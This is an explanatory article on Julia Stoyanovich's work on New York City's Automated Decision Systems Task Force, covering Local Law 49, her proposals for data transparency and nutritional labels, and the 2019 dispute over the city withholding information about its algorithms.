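# Julia Stoyanovich on the New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force

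## The 2018 law, the Task Force and Stoyanovich's appointment

In May 2018, Mayor Bill de Blasio appointed city officials and outside experts to the New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force. It was the first such body in an American city. Its job was to recommend how the city should oversee the software its agencies use to make or help make decisions, and it reported in November 2019. One of the outside members was Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist then at Drexel University in Philadelphia. By the spring of 2019, she was saying publicly that the city had withheld the information the members needed.

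The city assigns children to public schools partly through matching software, and the Fire Department has used algorithms to decide which buildings to inspect for fire safety, as Gizmodo reported when de Blasio announced the Task Force. According to Drexel University's *N.Y. Mayor Taps Drexel Professor For First Algorithm Quality-Control Task Force*, officials also used algorithms to decide where to put firehouses, distribute police officers, give out food stamps, allocate public housing and look for Medicaid fraud.

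The New York City Council's *A Local Law in relation to automated decision systems used by agencies* (2018), usually known as Local Law 49, defines automated decision systems (ADS) as "computerized implementations of algorithms" that serve "to make or assist in making decisions." The definition covers machine learning, where software derives its rules from past data, as well as simpler data processing. It also includes programs that only assist a decision, such as one that ranks buildings for a fire inspector who is free to ignore the ranking. Task Force members later argued over how broad the definition is. The law applies only to systems that an agency uses for decisions affecting the public, and only to agencies whose heads the mayor appoints, which excludes the offices of separately elected officials such as the comptroller.

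### From source code to a task force

The law began as a much shorter and tougher bill. James Vacca, a Council member from the Bronx who chaired the Committee on Technology and was in his last term, had long believed that the two police precincts in his district had too few officers. He complained in Government Technology's *Could New York City's AI Transparency Bill Be a Model* that nobody in the department could tell him how it arrived at the number. He had the same trouble with public housing, where people told him that a computer made the assignments but not on what basis. He also credited an investigation by the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica into racial bias in the scores that courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend.

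On August 24, 2017, Vacca introduced a bill, Int. 1696. It was 71 words long, according to Kagan's *A Case for Clarity In the Age of Algorithmic Injustice*, and would have added two duties to the city's open data law. An agency that used an algorithm to target services, impose penalties or police people would have had to publish the source code and let members of the public submit their own data and see the results. Agencies would have had four months to comply.

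The second duty, self-testing, is often overlooked in accounts of the bill. It would have let people see what results a system produced without reading the source code that set out its rules. An applicant for housing, for example, could have entered the details of an imaginary household, noted the outcome, then changed one detail and tried again.

The fullest history of what happened next comes from *Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson, 2019), which researchers and civil liberties groups wrote as a critical companion to the city's own report. Its editor, Rashida Richardson, had testified on the bill for the New York Civil Liberties Union, so this is a participant's account, though its dates for the bill's passage and return match the city clerk's certificate. Stoyanovich spoke at the committee's hearing on October 16, 2017, which drew a standing-room crowd. Most members of the public who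 testified supported the bill, and some of them suggested amendments.

City officials doubted that agencies could carry out the bill as written, and they worried that publishing code would expose the city's technical systems to attack and let people "game" the systems once they understood them. Representatives of the mayor's office also raised concerns about New Yorkers' privacy, according to ProPublica's *New York City Moves to Create Accountability for Algorithms*. The police said they would lose a tactical advantage. Technology companies objected to publishing code they owned, and the administration had a related worry about its contracts with vendors. Greyerbiehl (2020), in *Automated Decision Systems Task Force*, gives that worry as the reason the source-code requirement was dropped.

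Kagan, who sympathized with Vacca, doubted that the code would have told anyone much. She downloaded the published source code of a home internet router and found that, apart from the instructions for building it, the files meant nothing to a human reader. New York City's medical examiner had built a program to analyze complex DNA samples, and its results had been used in thousands of criminal cases. That same autumn, a federal judge lifted the order that kept the program's code secret, and ProPublica published it. But as Kagan points out, outsiders learned what the code implied only from a 60-page review by a master's student in computer science. Ellen Goodman, a Rutgers law professor who helped prepare expert testimony for the Council, told Government Technology that the city did not need to disclose source code as long as someone independent audited the systems for bias.

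So even people who wanted the city to be more open could reasonably argue for dropping the source-code rule. But the bill lost its other disclosure requirements too. Richardson reports that an intermediate draft, circulated in October and November, would have required the mayor to publish a list of every ADS in city agencies, with the purpose of each and the decisions it fed into. The mayor would also have had to publish either a plan for releasing technical information or a detailed statement of what prevented its release. That draft included a task force in addition to these duties. On December 7 the committee took up a version that kept the task force and removed every disclosure requirement.

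Richardson attributes the change to "legislative negotiations" and gives no further reason. A list of names and purposes reveals no code, and a parent probably could not game the school match just by learning that it exists. The police might still have objected to naming their tools, and they had spent that summer fighting a separate bill on surveillance technology.

The Council passed the amended bill on December 11, 2017, by 47 votes to none. Vacca was untroubled by the changes, calling them "part of the normal legislative process" for a bill he had known to be ambitious. Julia Powles, a researcher at New York University (NYU) who had also testified, was disappointed and thought the Council had settled on a task force because nobody would object to one. The Sunlight Foundation's *New York City commits to open data and open code* (2017) described the law as flawed but still a new standard.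 De Blasio returned the bill on January 17, 2018, without signing or vetoing it, and it became Local Law 49.

### What the law asked for

The Task Force had 18 months from its creation to send the mayor and the speaker of the Council a report. The New York City Council listed six matters on which the report had to make recommendations, lettered (a) to (f):

- (a) criteria for choosing which agency systems the other procedures should cover;
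- (b) a procedure by which a person affected by a decision can request and receive an explanation of it and of its basis;
- (c) a procedure for finding out whether a system has a disproportionate impact, that is, a worse effect on people of a particular age, race, religion, national origin, gender, disability, sexual orientation, citizenship status or one of several other protected categories;
- (d) a procedure for dealing with cases where such a system has harmed someone;
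- (e) a process for publishing enough about each system that the public can "meaningfully assess" how it works and how the city uses it, with technical information "where appropriate";
- (f) whether it is feasible to archive the systems, the data behind their predictive rules and the data fed into them.

These differ considerably in strength. Item (f) covers only feasibility and leaves out any system the city had retired before the law took effect. Item (d) covers a person harmed by a system only if that system is found to have a disproportionate impact on a protected group. If a program wrongly cut off benefits through an error that affected everyone at the same rate, a person who lost them could ask for an explanation under (b) but would not be covered by (d). Item (e) is the closest to what Vacca originally wanted, but the Task Force was only to propose a process for disclosure, and no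 agency had to disclose anything in the meantime.

None of the six items calls for a survey of the systems the city already had, but many people read the law as if one did. Stoyanovich's slides about the bill, *Algorithmic and Data Transparency in NYC Agencies*, summarized it as creating a task force that "surveys current use of algorithms and data in City agencies" and then develops procedures. ProPublica described it in much the same way. Even the Task Force's final report (New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force, 2019) describes the mandate as examining how the city uses ADS and then making recommendations. According to Richardson, when the list of systems was dropped from the bill, no city official said that compiling one would be beyond the Task Force's remit. Expecting a survey was reasonable, since it is awkward to write criteria for sorting systems that one has never seen.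 But the expectation rested on inference from the text, and the Council had just removed the passage that would have settled the point.

### The limits in the text

The Council required the Task Force to include people with expertise in the fairness, accountability and transparency of automated decisions, and people from nonprofit groups that represent New Yorkers affected by the systems. The mayor or the mayor's designee could otherwise choose the members and chair freely. In December 2017, the programmer Sumana Harihareswara, who had spoken at the October hearing, noted in *Bill 1696 and Learning Old Systems* that the bill didn't guarantee the Council a say in appointments or provide for public hearings (Harihareswara, 2017).

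The law's last substantive clause states that nothing in the law requires compliance with the recommendations, or disclosure of information if disclosing it would violate local, state or federal law, interfere with a police investigation or police operations, compromise public health or safety, or reveal proprietary information. An earlier provision allowed the mayor, the designee or the chair to limit who attended or took part in any meeting that might deal with such information.

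These clauses do not forbid the city from sharing information with members, though other laws might in particular cases. The provision on meetings even seems to assume that some sessions would deal with confidential material, since there would otherwise be little reason to keep members out of them. But the law gave members no right to demand documents or question an agency, which mattered because the later dispute centered on access. Before the mayor had appointed anyone, Powles told Government Technology that the Task Force could not investigate. If an agency declined to describe its systems, members could do little more than ask again or complain to the Council.

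Goodman worried more specifically that the Task Force would defer too readily to companies' broad claims of trade secrecy. Where a vendor had written the software, the exception for proprietary information could exempt much of the information that item (e) was meant to make public.

### Stoyanovich and the other members

Stoyanovich earned a doctorate in computer science at Columbia University and worked on what she calls responsible data management. Much research on algorithmic fairness examines the finished model and its outputs, but she also studied whose records are collected, how programmers clean and combine them, what they leave out, and how the results are ranked. She led a project on the foundations of responsible data management, funded by the National Science Foundation, and advised Philadelphia's city government on its digital services.

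She also tried to shape the Task Force before it existed. On January 22, 2018, five days after the bill came back unsigned, she signed a letter to de Blasio about whom to appoint, along with researchers and advocates from the AI Now Institute, the Brennan Center for Justice, the Legal Aid Society and other groups. In the letter, *NYC Automated Decision Systems Task Force* (Cahn, Narayanan, boyd and colleagues, 2018), they asked for computer scientists with expertise in data management, among many other specialists, and suggested names, including Stoyanovich's and those of several other signatories. They wanted appointees to disclose any ties to companies that sold such systems to the city. They also advised the mayor to leave out the Police Department, the Mayor's Office of Criminal Justice and the medical examiner's office, because litigation or public criticism over their use of ADS could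 create a conflict of interest.

De Blasio followed some of this advice. He announced the Task Force on May 16, 2018, in the New York City Office of the Mayor's *Mayor de Blasio Announces First-in-Nation Task Force to Examine Automated Decision Systems* (2018). Its members included Stoyanovich, listed under her Drexel affiliation, and at least three others whom the signatories had proposed: Meredith Whittaker of AI Now, Khalil Cumberbatch of the Fortune Society, and Brittny Saunders of the city's Commission on Human Rights, who became a co-chair. But the mayor also gave places to the Police Department and the Office of Criminal Justice. That choice had some merit, since those agencies knew their own systems better than any outsider could, and the Task Force later described expertise from inside government as critical to its work.

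Stoyanovich welcomed the appointment. She told Technical.ly that the members came mainly from technology law and public policy, and that "only a handful" had technical expertise in computer science. The biographies in the final report support this, listing two members with doctorates in computer science, Stoyanovich and Jeannette Wing of Columbia. Stoyanovich said she wanted to turn her research into recommendations that agencies could act on.

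Press reports from that week give different sizes for the New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force. Technical.ly wrote of 14 experts, which matches the two co-chairs plus the twelve outside members in the mayor's announcement, while StateScoop's *To be fair, New York City assembles algorithm task force* gives 16. The mayor's office had named six agencies but not yet the people who would represent them. The figure to use is the Task Force's own final count of 17 members and three chairs, all volunteers.

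Of the 17, six represented city agencies: the Administration for Children's Services, the Department of Education, the Department of Social Services, the Department of Transportation, the Office of Criminal Justice and the police. The other eleven came from outside. Most worked at universities or research institutes, three came from advocacy organizations, and one, Julie Samuels, ran Tech:NYC, the industry group that had suggested at the 2017 hearing that there might be better ways to meet Vacca's concerns. Another outside appointee, the cybersecurity lawyer Judith Germano, had left by then. The three chairs were all city officials. Saunders served throughout, Jeff Thamkittikasem, director of the Mayor's Office of Operations, had replaced Emily Newman, and Kelly Jin, the city's chief analytics officer, had joined them. Outsiders therefore held a narrow majority of the 20 places, but the administration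 ran the meetings.

Stoyanovich changed jobs while serving on the Task Force but kept her seat. In April 2019, she testified before the Council with Solon Barocas, a fellow Task Force member from Cornell University and Microsoft Research. By then she was an assistant professor at NYU's Tandon School of Engineering and Center for Data Science, according to the biography in *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas before New York City Council* (Stoyanovich and Barocas, 2019).

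The main dates after the appointments, most of them from Richardson, are these:

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| May 16, 2018 | De Blasio announces the Task Force |
| August 17, 2018 | Advocates and researchers send it their recommendations |
| November 2018 | Its website opens |
| April 4, 2019 | The Council's Committee on Technology holds an oversight hearing |
| April 30, 2019 | First public forum, on fairness and accountability |
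| May 30, 2019 | Second public forum, on transparency |
| July to September 2019 | Community meetings in Queens, Staten Island and the Bronx |
| November 19, 2019 | De Blasio releases the final report |

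## What Stoyanovich said transparency in city government requires

In her 2018 slides on Local Law 49, Stoyanovich made six numbered points about what the city would have to do to be open about its ADS. The slides give each point only a few words, and most of her reasons are in two longer texts. *Follow the Data! Algorithmic Transparency Starts with Data Transparency* (2018) is an essay she wrote with Bill Howe of the University of Washington, which the think tank New America reposted that December. She gave the second, *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich before New York City Council Committee on Technology* (2019), on February 12, and said in it that the opinions were her own and not the Task Force's.

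### Source code and its limits

Her first point was that releasing an algorithm's source code does not make the algorithm transparent. Releasing the code helps, but she called it "sometimes unnecessary and often insufficient." *Transparency, Fairness, Data Protection, Neutrality* (Abiteboul and Stoyanovich, 2019), an article she wrote with the French computer scientist Serge Abiteboul, is a little more favorable. It calls publication a significant step, provided that the code is readable, well documented and complete.

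The argument goes back to a blog post that Stoyanovich wrote with Ellen Goodman, the Rutgers law professor, in August 2016, a year before Vacca's bill. They used the term "syntactic transparency" for disclosing the rules an algorithm follows. They argued that people could have all the rules and still not understand the results.

A published scoring formula doesn't show which factors decide a ranking unless people can also see the applicants' data. In an invented example, an agency ranks applicants for a service by a published score of 0.5A + 0.5B, where A and B are ratings out of 100. Among the applicants, A ranges only from 90 to 92, while B ranges from 10 to 90. Differences in A can change a score by at most one point and differences in B by up to 40, so B decides nearly every ranking despite the equal weights. An applicant with 92 on A and 40 on B scores 66, and ranks below an applicant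 who has the lowest A rating, 90, but 43 on B, for a score of 66.5.

Stoyanovich and Goodman found the same thing in real data on 51 computer science departments. They tried a formula that gave a weight of 0.5 to students' average score on the GRE (an admissions test), 0.3 to a measure of publications and 0.2 to the number of faculty. The GRE had little effect despite having the largest weight, because the departments' averages were so close. The number of faculty separated the top departments from the rest, even though it had the smallest weight, because it varied most. Large departments also publish more, so the formula in effect counted size twice.

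### Why the data matter

Her second point, which follows from the first, is that algorithmic transparency requires data transparency. Machine learning depends on data even more than the invented formula does, because programmers use past data to produce the rules themselves. The same algorithm trained on two datasets may make different predictions and different kinds of mistakes. *Follow the Data!* gives the example of predictive policing. Where police records reflect a long history of heavier policing in poor and mostly African-American neighborhoods, software trained on those records will send officers back to the same places. Stoyanovich and Howe thought that disclosing the algorithm was neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding that error, and that people needed to know how the police collected the records.

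She applied the point to simpler systems too. Some communities use a survey called the VI-SPDAT to decide which homeless people to help first. It turns answers into a risk score without machine learning. The software that matches New York children to schools doesn't predict anything. But people used data to design and check both, and she argued that outsiders cannot judge whether such methods work without knowing what those data were.

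Stoyanovich overstated the case when she told the Council that without the training data "it is impossible to know how an algorithm would actually behave." That is true of an untrained algorithm, but once a system is finished, anyone with access to it can enter cases and look at the results, as Vacca's self-testing rule would have allowed. Such tests show what the system does with the chosen cases, but they can't establish whether the records used to train it were suitable. Stoyanovich didn't oppose self-testing, and in 2016 she and Goodman had suggested a tool that would let people change their details and see the effect on their rank.

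Stoyanovich and Howe also asked readers to imagine a woman who enters her data into a system that ranks people for access to a service and learns only that her score is 42. She can't tell why she got that score, how she compares with others or what she could do to improve it. They wanted explanations that would answer all three questions. But the agency can't tell her how she compares without releasing some information about other people.

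### What an agency can publish when the records are private

Stoyanovich's third point was that data transparency does not mean making all data public. Agencies should release the data they used to train and check a system whenever they can, but much of it is too sensitive to release. Removing names does not solve the problem. Her testimony cites a 1997 case in which Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, matched anonymized hospital records against public voter rolls and identified the governor of Massachusetts.

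For data that an agency cannot release, Stoyanovich and Howe proposed that it publish:

- summaries of the statistical properties that matter for interpreting the decisions, with protection for the people in the data;
- synthetic data, meaning artificial records with similar statistics, where these would help;
- how it collected and processed the data, including its assumptions and its rules for whom to include;
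- known sources of bias and problems of quality;
- its grounds for thinking the data fit for the particular use.

The last item is there because agencies often reuse data gathered for another purpose. A dataset that is good enough for counting shelter beds may be unsuitable for predicting which families will need one.

For the summaries, Abiteboul and Stoyanovich mention differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise to published figures so that they reveal very little about any one person. For synthetic data, Stoyanovich, Howe and Haoyue Ping had built a tool, DataSynthesizer. Stoyanovich's 2021 course slides, *Interpretability & Legal Frameworks*, show how it works. The software first describes each column of the real table. For age, for example, it records the lowest and highest values, the distribution between them and the share of missing entries. It then generates new rows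 that fit the description, and a third component compares the new table with the old one. Outsiders can analyze the artificial table without seeing a real person's record, but they can find only the patterns that the description captured.

The public has a harder time checking any of this. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied disclosure laws for companies that build generative AI. They concluded that written documentation is enough to learn what a developer did to improve its data, but that an auditor who wants to know how representative the data are needs a large random sample or the whole dataset. The same would presumably hold for a city agency. If it published only summaries, New Yorkers would have to trust the agency's honesty unless someone outside it could see the records.

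### Interpretability and the nutritional label

Fourth, she said that people can act on a disclosure only if they can interpret it. She wanted agencies to explain a system's "assumptions and effects, not details of operation," and to involve people without technical training. In the invented example, the agency would have to state that rating B decides nearly every case.

Her main proposal for doing this was the nutritional label. She and Goodman sketched one for rankings in 2016, and by May 2018 she and colleagues had built Ranking Facts, a web tool that produced them automatically. Stoyanovich and Howe describe the label's parts in *Refining the Concept of a Nutritional Label for Data and Models*. "Recipe" gives the formula and its weights. "Ingredients" lists the attributes that most affect the result, in order of importance. "Stability" shows whether small changes in the data would reshuffle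 the ranking. "Fairness" shows how different groups fare, and "Diversity" shows whether the top of the list includes them. For the invented score, the recipe would show equal weights, and the ingredients should put B far ahead of A.

The label has to be short and clear, follow a standard so that people can compare systems, and be concrete enough for someone to decide whether to use the data. Stoyanovich and Howe also wanted other software to be able to read the labels, and wanted each label to stay with its dataset as programmers copied and combined it. Programmers can't make the label for a combined dataset just by adding up the old labels, because a group that is well represented in each of two datasets may nearly vanish when a programmer keeps only the people who appear in both.

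In *Teaching Responsible Data Science* (2019), written with Armanda Lewis, Stoyanovich conceded that labels obscure the more complex aspects of a model to keep the format compact. That may be acceptable for a parent looking at the school match, but an auditor would need more. Members of the Task Force later drew on this research for the ADS Cards, a longer questionnaire for the people who build and run a system.

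### Building it in from the start

The fifth point was "transparency by design, not as an afterthought." Stoyanovich thought most research on fairness assumed that the data going into a model were clean and reliable. Much of the bias may already be present before the model produces its results, and nobody can reconstruct what happened to the data unless someone recorded it at the time.

*Follow the Data!* uses services for homeless people as an example. Agencies offer emergency shelter, temporary rehousing and permanent supportive housing. They have begun to analyze data to predict which service would suit a person and to measure which services work. The data comes from local databases called Homeless Management Information Systems, which often have many missing values, unclear column names and different kinds of entry in the same column.

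An analyst first has to clean the records and combine them with data from elsewhere. Stoyanovich and Howe warn that deleting records with missing values, or joining two datasets, may introduce bias. Suppose people who have fled a violent home leave their last address blank more often than others do. If the analyst deletes every incomplete record, many of these people will be missing from the data, and a model trained on the rest will predict poorly what helps them. Records may also be missing because a computer system failed or because a rule forbade sharing them. The analyst can't tell this from the table, so someone has to attach a note explaining it.

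Next the analyst selects and ranks records. The essay's example is a request for data from Queens, Brooklyn and Manhattan in which ages and genders match the census and no single ethnic group dominates the top of the list. Meeting all these conditions at once is difficult, and each choice changes who is in the data. Abiteboul and Stoyanovich show why this stage matters with an example in which a search returns 900 men and 100 women, though women are half the population, and the agency wants to select equal numbers of each. If it picks 50 men and 50 women, a woman in the pool has nine times a man's chance of being selected. If a broader search returned 1,000 men and 500 women, the same selection would give a woman only twice a man's chance. They thought broadening the search would be a better remedy than correcting the results at the end.

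The analyst trains a model or runs an existing one only after these steps. The analyst can then measure errors separately for each group, and a high error rate for one group is a reason to review the earlier steps.

Stoyanovich and Howe concluded that agencies cannot "patch" a system to make it transparent and accountable, and that the city would have to change how it builds and buys software. This was awkward for the Task Force, whose subject included systems that agencies already used, because the conclusion, taken literally, would mean rebuilding them. The slides are also consistent with a milder reading, that an agency should write down what it still knows about an old system's data and apply the full standard to the next system it buys.

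### Time, money and a shared infrastructure

Stoyanovich's sixth point was that transparency is "a challenge and an opportunity," with much research under way but no finished solution. *Follow the Data!* offers the European Union's data protection regulation as a comparison. Organizations had about two years to prepare for the regulation, which European lawmakers approved in April 2016 and authorities could enforce from May 2018. She noted that it was attracting heavy investment in technology in Europe, and she hoped the New York law would do the same. The slides suggest building on the city's open data law and drawing on the public, researchers and other governments' experience.

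By February 2019 she had a more specific proposal, that the city treat a shared system for exchanging data as a strategic and operational priority. Agencies need one another's data to coordinate their services, regulators need it for oversight, and the public needs some access to understand the algorithms. She argued that one system could serve all three, which would spread the cost.

There would be several levels of access. Anyone could use the open data. If records were sensitive and the parties had no established trust, the city could release synthetic data or summaries. If the parties had established trust, the city could use technical controls to limit who saw the records and what they did with them. For the most sensitive data there would be "clean rooms," secure environments where approved people can analyze records without taking them away. An auditor in a clean room could make the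 check that Shen and colleagues think documentation alone does not permit.

In her testimony, Stoyanovich did not estimate the system's cost or name an office to run it. She left the legal and organizational side mostly to two NYU colleagues who spoke at the same hearing, Julia Lane and Stefaan Verhulst. A system that makes it easier for agencies to share records could also make it easier for them to misuse those records. Stoyanovich's answer was to control access, which depends on someone enforcing the controls.

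### Whether transparency makes anyone accountable

An agency could do everything in the six points and still refuse to change a bad system. danah boyd, the founder of the research institute Data & Society, had raised this problem in *Transparency ≠ Accountability* (2016). boyd agreed that an algorithm is meaningless without its data, but thought that calls for transparency distracted people from deciding what values a system should serve and "who has the power to adjust the system." One of boyd's examples is the software that sets shifts in shops, which managers have told programmers to design for maximum efficiency. Workers end up with erratic hours and double shifts, which they would still have to work even if they understood why the software assigned them.

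The law professor Hannah Bloch-Wehba describes similar criticism in *Transparency's AI Problem* (Knight Institute, 2021), including Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford's complaint that people confuse seeing inside a system with having the power to govern it.

The comparison with food labels adds to the difficulty. A shopper who dislikes what is on a label can buy something else, which may lead the manufacturer to change the recipe, but someone applying for public housing usually has nowhere else to go. Stoyanovich, Van Bavel and West acknowledge in *The imperative of interpretable machines* (2020) that calorie labels do not always change how much people eat. One plausible reason they cite is that a customer short of money may choose a burger because it has more calories per dollar. Food labels may also be wrong. Shen and colleagues report that American regulators sampled products in 1994 and found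 that 48 percent had labels misstating their vitamin A and C content, and that the regulators later stopped random checks.

Stoyanovich has answered part of the objection. In 2016, she and Goodman replied to scholars who preferred testing algorithms to disclosing them. They accepted audits and other tests as valid, but objected to leaving all the work to the people affected when the vendor could explain the system more cheaply. They said who should explain the system, but not who has to act on what the explanation reveals. In *Nutritional Labels for Data and Models* (2019), she and Howe went further, defining interpretability as allowing people to understand, trust and, if necessary, contest a process and its results.

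To contest a decision, though, a person needs both grounds and an official who has to listen. The six points deal with the grounds. The Task Force's mandate under Local Law 49 included a procedure for dealing with harm, which her essay with Howe mentions. But none of the slides, the essay or the February testimony proposes how an appeal should work or who could order an agency to stop using a system.

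Stoyanovich and colleagues called for experiments to find out which kinds of disclosure work. They listed as an open question whether making a label would lead programmers to change the algorithm. In her 2021 slides, Stoyanovich presented nutritional labels as the answer to whether an explanation has succeeded, then asked, "but do they work?"

Still, disclosure may be necessary for holding an agency to account even if, as the objection shows, it is not enough. When a judge let ProPublica publish the code of the medical examiner's DNA program, defendants and their lawyers gained something specific to argue about, even though most of them could not have read the code. Bloch-Wehba similarly argues that democratic control depends on public disclosure, and suggests that governments make data sharing a condition of their contracts with vendors. A city has real power over a vendor if it refuses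 to buy a system that has not been explained. Stoyanovich and Howe had already said that transparency would affect what software the city buys, but they did not spell out a data-sharing condition.

Stoyanovich later put more weight on legal duties. In April 2019, she and Barocas asked the Council to give the Task Force legal authority to request information if the city was still not forthcoming. She supported a bill on hiring software in another *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich before New York City Council Committee on Technology* (2020), given that November. According to the official summary, which Wood (2022) quotes in *Interpretability & Legal Frameworks*, the bill would have barred vendors from selling such software without a bias audit within the past year, required employers to tell candidates that they had used it, and penalized violators.

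## The dispute over access to the city's systems

In the Fast Company essay *The first effort to regulate AI was a spectacular failure*, Albert Fox Cahn, a lawyer and former Task Force member, wrote that by January 2019 members were growing angry that the city would not tell them what systems it used. Stoyanovich took the complaint to the City Council on April 4, at a hearing on the Task Force's progress held by the Committee on Technology, which Peter Koo now chaired.

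### What Stoyanovich and Barocas told the Council

In their joint written testimony, Stoyanovich and Barocas said that members had asked many times for information about the city's ADS and received none. The city had not identified "even a single system." Yet the law required the Task Force to recommend how the city should explain these systems, test them for bias and disclose how they work. Stoyanovich and Barocas argued that the members could not do this without some knowledge of real systems, and that a report based on hypothetical examples would be too abstract to apply.

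The chairs confirmed the factual part of this at the hearing. Richardson reports that, almost eleven months after de Blasio announced the Task Force, they admitted it had not reviewed any city system or agreed on what counted as one. The city had given members some briefings, and the Task Force's final report mentions sessions on purchasing, privacy rules, administrative hearings and enforcement of the city's human rights law. These covered the rules surrounding an agency's software and would have helped members design an appeal, but did not show how any particular system worked.

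On April 3, the day before the hearing, the city had suggested that two examples might be forthcoming. It gave no date.

Members had also tried to design a questionnaire, called ADS Cards, to get the information. According to Stoyanovich and Barocas, the cards drew on Stoyanovich's nutritional label and two similar proposals, "model cards" for trained models and "datasheets" for datasets. An agency could presumably have filled in much of a card without handing over code or anyone's records. But at the start of 2019 the city had the Task Force abandon the cards, "for reasons that remain unclear."

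The final report doesn't mention the cards. It says some members wanted agencies to report highly detailed information about each system, including why they used it, its technical features and any evaluations. Others worried that too much detail in the recommendations would suggest more certainty than the Task Force had. The same disagreement may have ended the work on the cards, though neither the report nor the testimony makes the connection.

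Stoyanovich and Barocas asked the Council to urge the city to give Task Force members enough information and examples, and to amend the law so that members could demand these if the city still withheld them. They also asked the Council to oversee the Task Force more actively and to allow members more time if they needed it, since it was "more important to do this work right than to do it quickly." They added that members did not know how or why the city made decisions about the Task Force itself, and that this secrecy made them doubt whether the city would take recommendations about transparency seriously.

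Other witnesses had similar complaints. In *Open Algorithms Law*, their testimony for the research institute Data & Society, Haven and Selbst (2019) asked the Council to make sure the Task Force could see details of the systems that specific agencies used. In *Statement of Albert Fox Cahn, Esq*, Cahn and O'Sullivan (2019) said that a private foundation with no official place on the Task Force had driven much of the first year's work and begun to draft the report. The city phased out the foundation's role after members objected.

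Stoyanovich was blunter in The Verge's *New York City’s algorithm task force is fracturing*, published on April 15. If no examples came, she said, "there was really no point in forming the task force at all," and she would not have joined if she had known it was a formality. She also worried that the problem might be the law, which in effect let city officials govern their own accountability. She was still "somewhat hopeful," she said, "although far less now."

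### The city's case

Jeff Thamkittikasem, the Task Force's chair, was the main speaker for the city. He told the Council that working out which tools the law covered had taken members a substantial amount of time, more than anyone expected. He said the Task Force would issue recommendations but would not produce a list of the city's algorithms. The text of Local Law 49 did not require such a list.

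Officials told the hearing that the law's definition was so broad it could include calculators, and that privacy and security concerns had kept them from handing over detailed information. Thamkittikasem told The Verge that some dissent was natural and called the Task Force "a great opportunity to have challenging conversations." The city was working on new examples, including two from the Departments of Transportation and Education, and he hoped to have them "in a couple of weeks."

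The final report describes the difficulties more fully. Under a literal reading of the law, an employee who adds up figures with a spreadsheet formula might be using an ADS. The city also has to protect residents' personal information, public safety, the security of its own infrastructure and certain proprietary information. Some members strongly believed that they had to review at least some of the systems in use. Others thought it would be hard to determine which tools qualified and whether the city could lawfully show them to the members. The report doesn't identify who held either view, so the disagreement may not have been strictly between officials and outsiders.

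Koo was not satisfied and wrote to Thamkittikasem on April 26. The letter is in the AI Now Institute's *New York City Automated Decision System Task Force Comments Compilation* (2019). Koo pointed out that Thamkittikasem had testified that he had taken no action to obtain examples, but had then told The Verge that two were on the way. He asked which two they were, which other agencies Thamkittikasem had contacted since the hearing, and how useful the recommendations could be if nobody had examined specific systems.

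### How much the members could do without real cases

The comments that outside groups sent to the Task Force that spring show how the details of a real case can lead to specific recommendations. The AI Now Institute wrote about the software that matches children to high schools. An error had recently caused 144 students to receive false rejections from one sought-after school. But the Education Department let families appeal a placement only on limited grounds, such as medical hardship, and an error by the system was not one of them. AI Now asked the Task Force to recommend changes to the appeals process, which a member who knew only that the city used "a matching algorithm" would have had no reason to suggest.

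Cynthia Conti-Cook of the Legal Aid Society gave another example, a scoring tool that the Department of Probation used when recommending sentences for young people. A Canadian team had built it with Canadian data, and she did not believe anyone had tested it on New Yorkers. Probation officers could depart from its result by only one step up or down, though judges could overrule them. General advice to keep a human in charge of the decision would not solve this problem, because the officer was already in charge but had little room to disagree with the tool.

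These examples support Stoyanovich and Barocas's claim that the Task Force could not give credible advice without some knowledge of the systems, but they also show that the claim was a little too strong. AI Now and Legal Aid had learned something about the systems without the city's help, from news reports and from representing clients, and they used it to make specific recommendations. Legal Aid even offered the Task Force its own analysis of another tool, which decides who is eligible for supervised release before trial. But outsiders could not easily supply information that only an agency or its vendor had, such as how it had prepared the data or what its own tests had found.

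The need for real cases also varied among the six matters in Local Law 49. Members could propose an office to receive complaints without having seen any software, but criteria for choosing which systems deserve scrutiny are much harder to write without real examples. The Task Force tried, and its final report says that a framework for ranking systems by priority would need "more time and examination" and might have to differ from agency to agency. Testing draft criteria on a dozen real systems would have been an obvious way to make progress.

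Some members wanted to keep the advice general so that it would apply both to agencies that do very different work and to tools that did not exist yet. That is a reasonable aim for the final text, but it does not justify writing the advice without first examining existing tools.

### Whether the definition stopped the city from naming a system

A week after the hearing, on April 11, AI Now published a chart of automated systems the city was known to use, compiled from press reports and other public documents. According to Koo's letter, the chart covered child welfare, criminal justice, education, fire, housing, public benefits and public health. The NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, a civil rights law organization, found four kinds of police technology in it: license plate readers, facial recognition, predictive policing and social media monitoring. The city comptroller had written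 to the chairs on March 26, before the hearing, with questions about eight types of system.

The breadth of the definition can't explain why the city had not named a single system by April. It may be unclear whether a spreadsheet is an ADS, but nobody seriously doubted that the school match was one. Officials had a better argument against producing a complete list, since a literal reading of the definition might include thousands of trivial tools. But Stoyanovich and Barocas had made a much smaller request, for examples and information about relevant systems.

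The law also applies only to decisions that affect the public, so it covers fewer tools than the talk of calculators implied. It could cover a spreadsheet that calculates a family's benefits, but it would not normally cover one that totals an office's paper costs.

MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps* reported that Meredith Whittaker of AI Now, another outside member, defended a broad definition that could include spreadsheets. One reason to include them, given in Cahn's Fast Company essay, is that some of the most powerful automation still runs on Excel or simple scripts. An agency could calculate the invented score of 0.5A + 0.5B in a spreadsheet, and the result could still decide who gets a service. If the definition covered only machine learning, the agency could escape review by using simpler software.

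Other members feared that such a wide definition would divert attention from the systems the Council had in mind and make the recommendations impossible to carry out. They had a point if every ADS was to trigger the same duties, because an agency can't reasonably audit every formula its staff write. The Task Force never agreed on a new definition, and after many months it turned to deciding which systems should get priority. This let members keep the wide definition while accepting that most of what it covered would get little attention.

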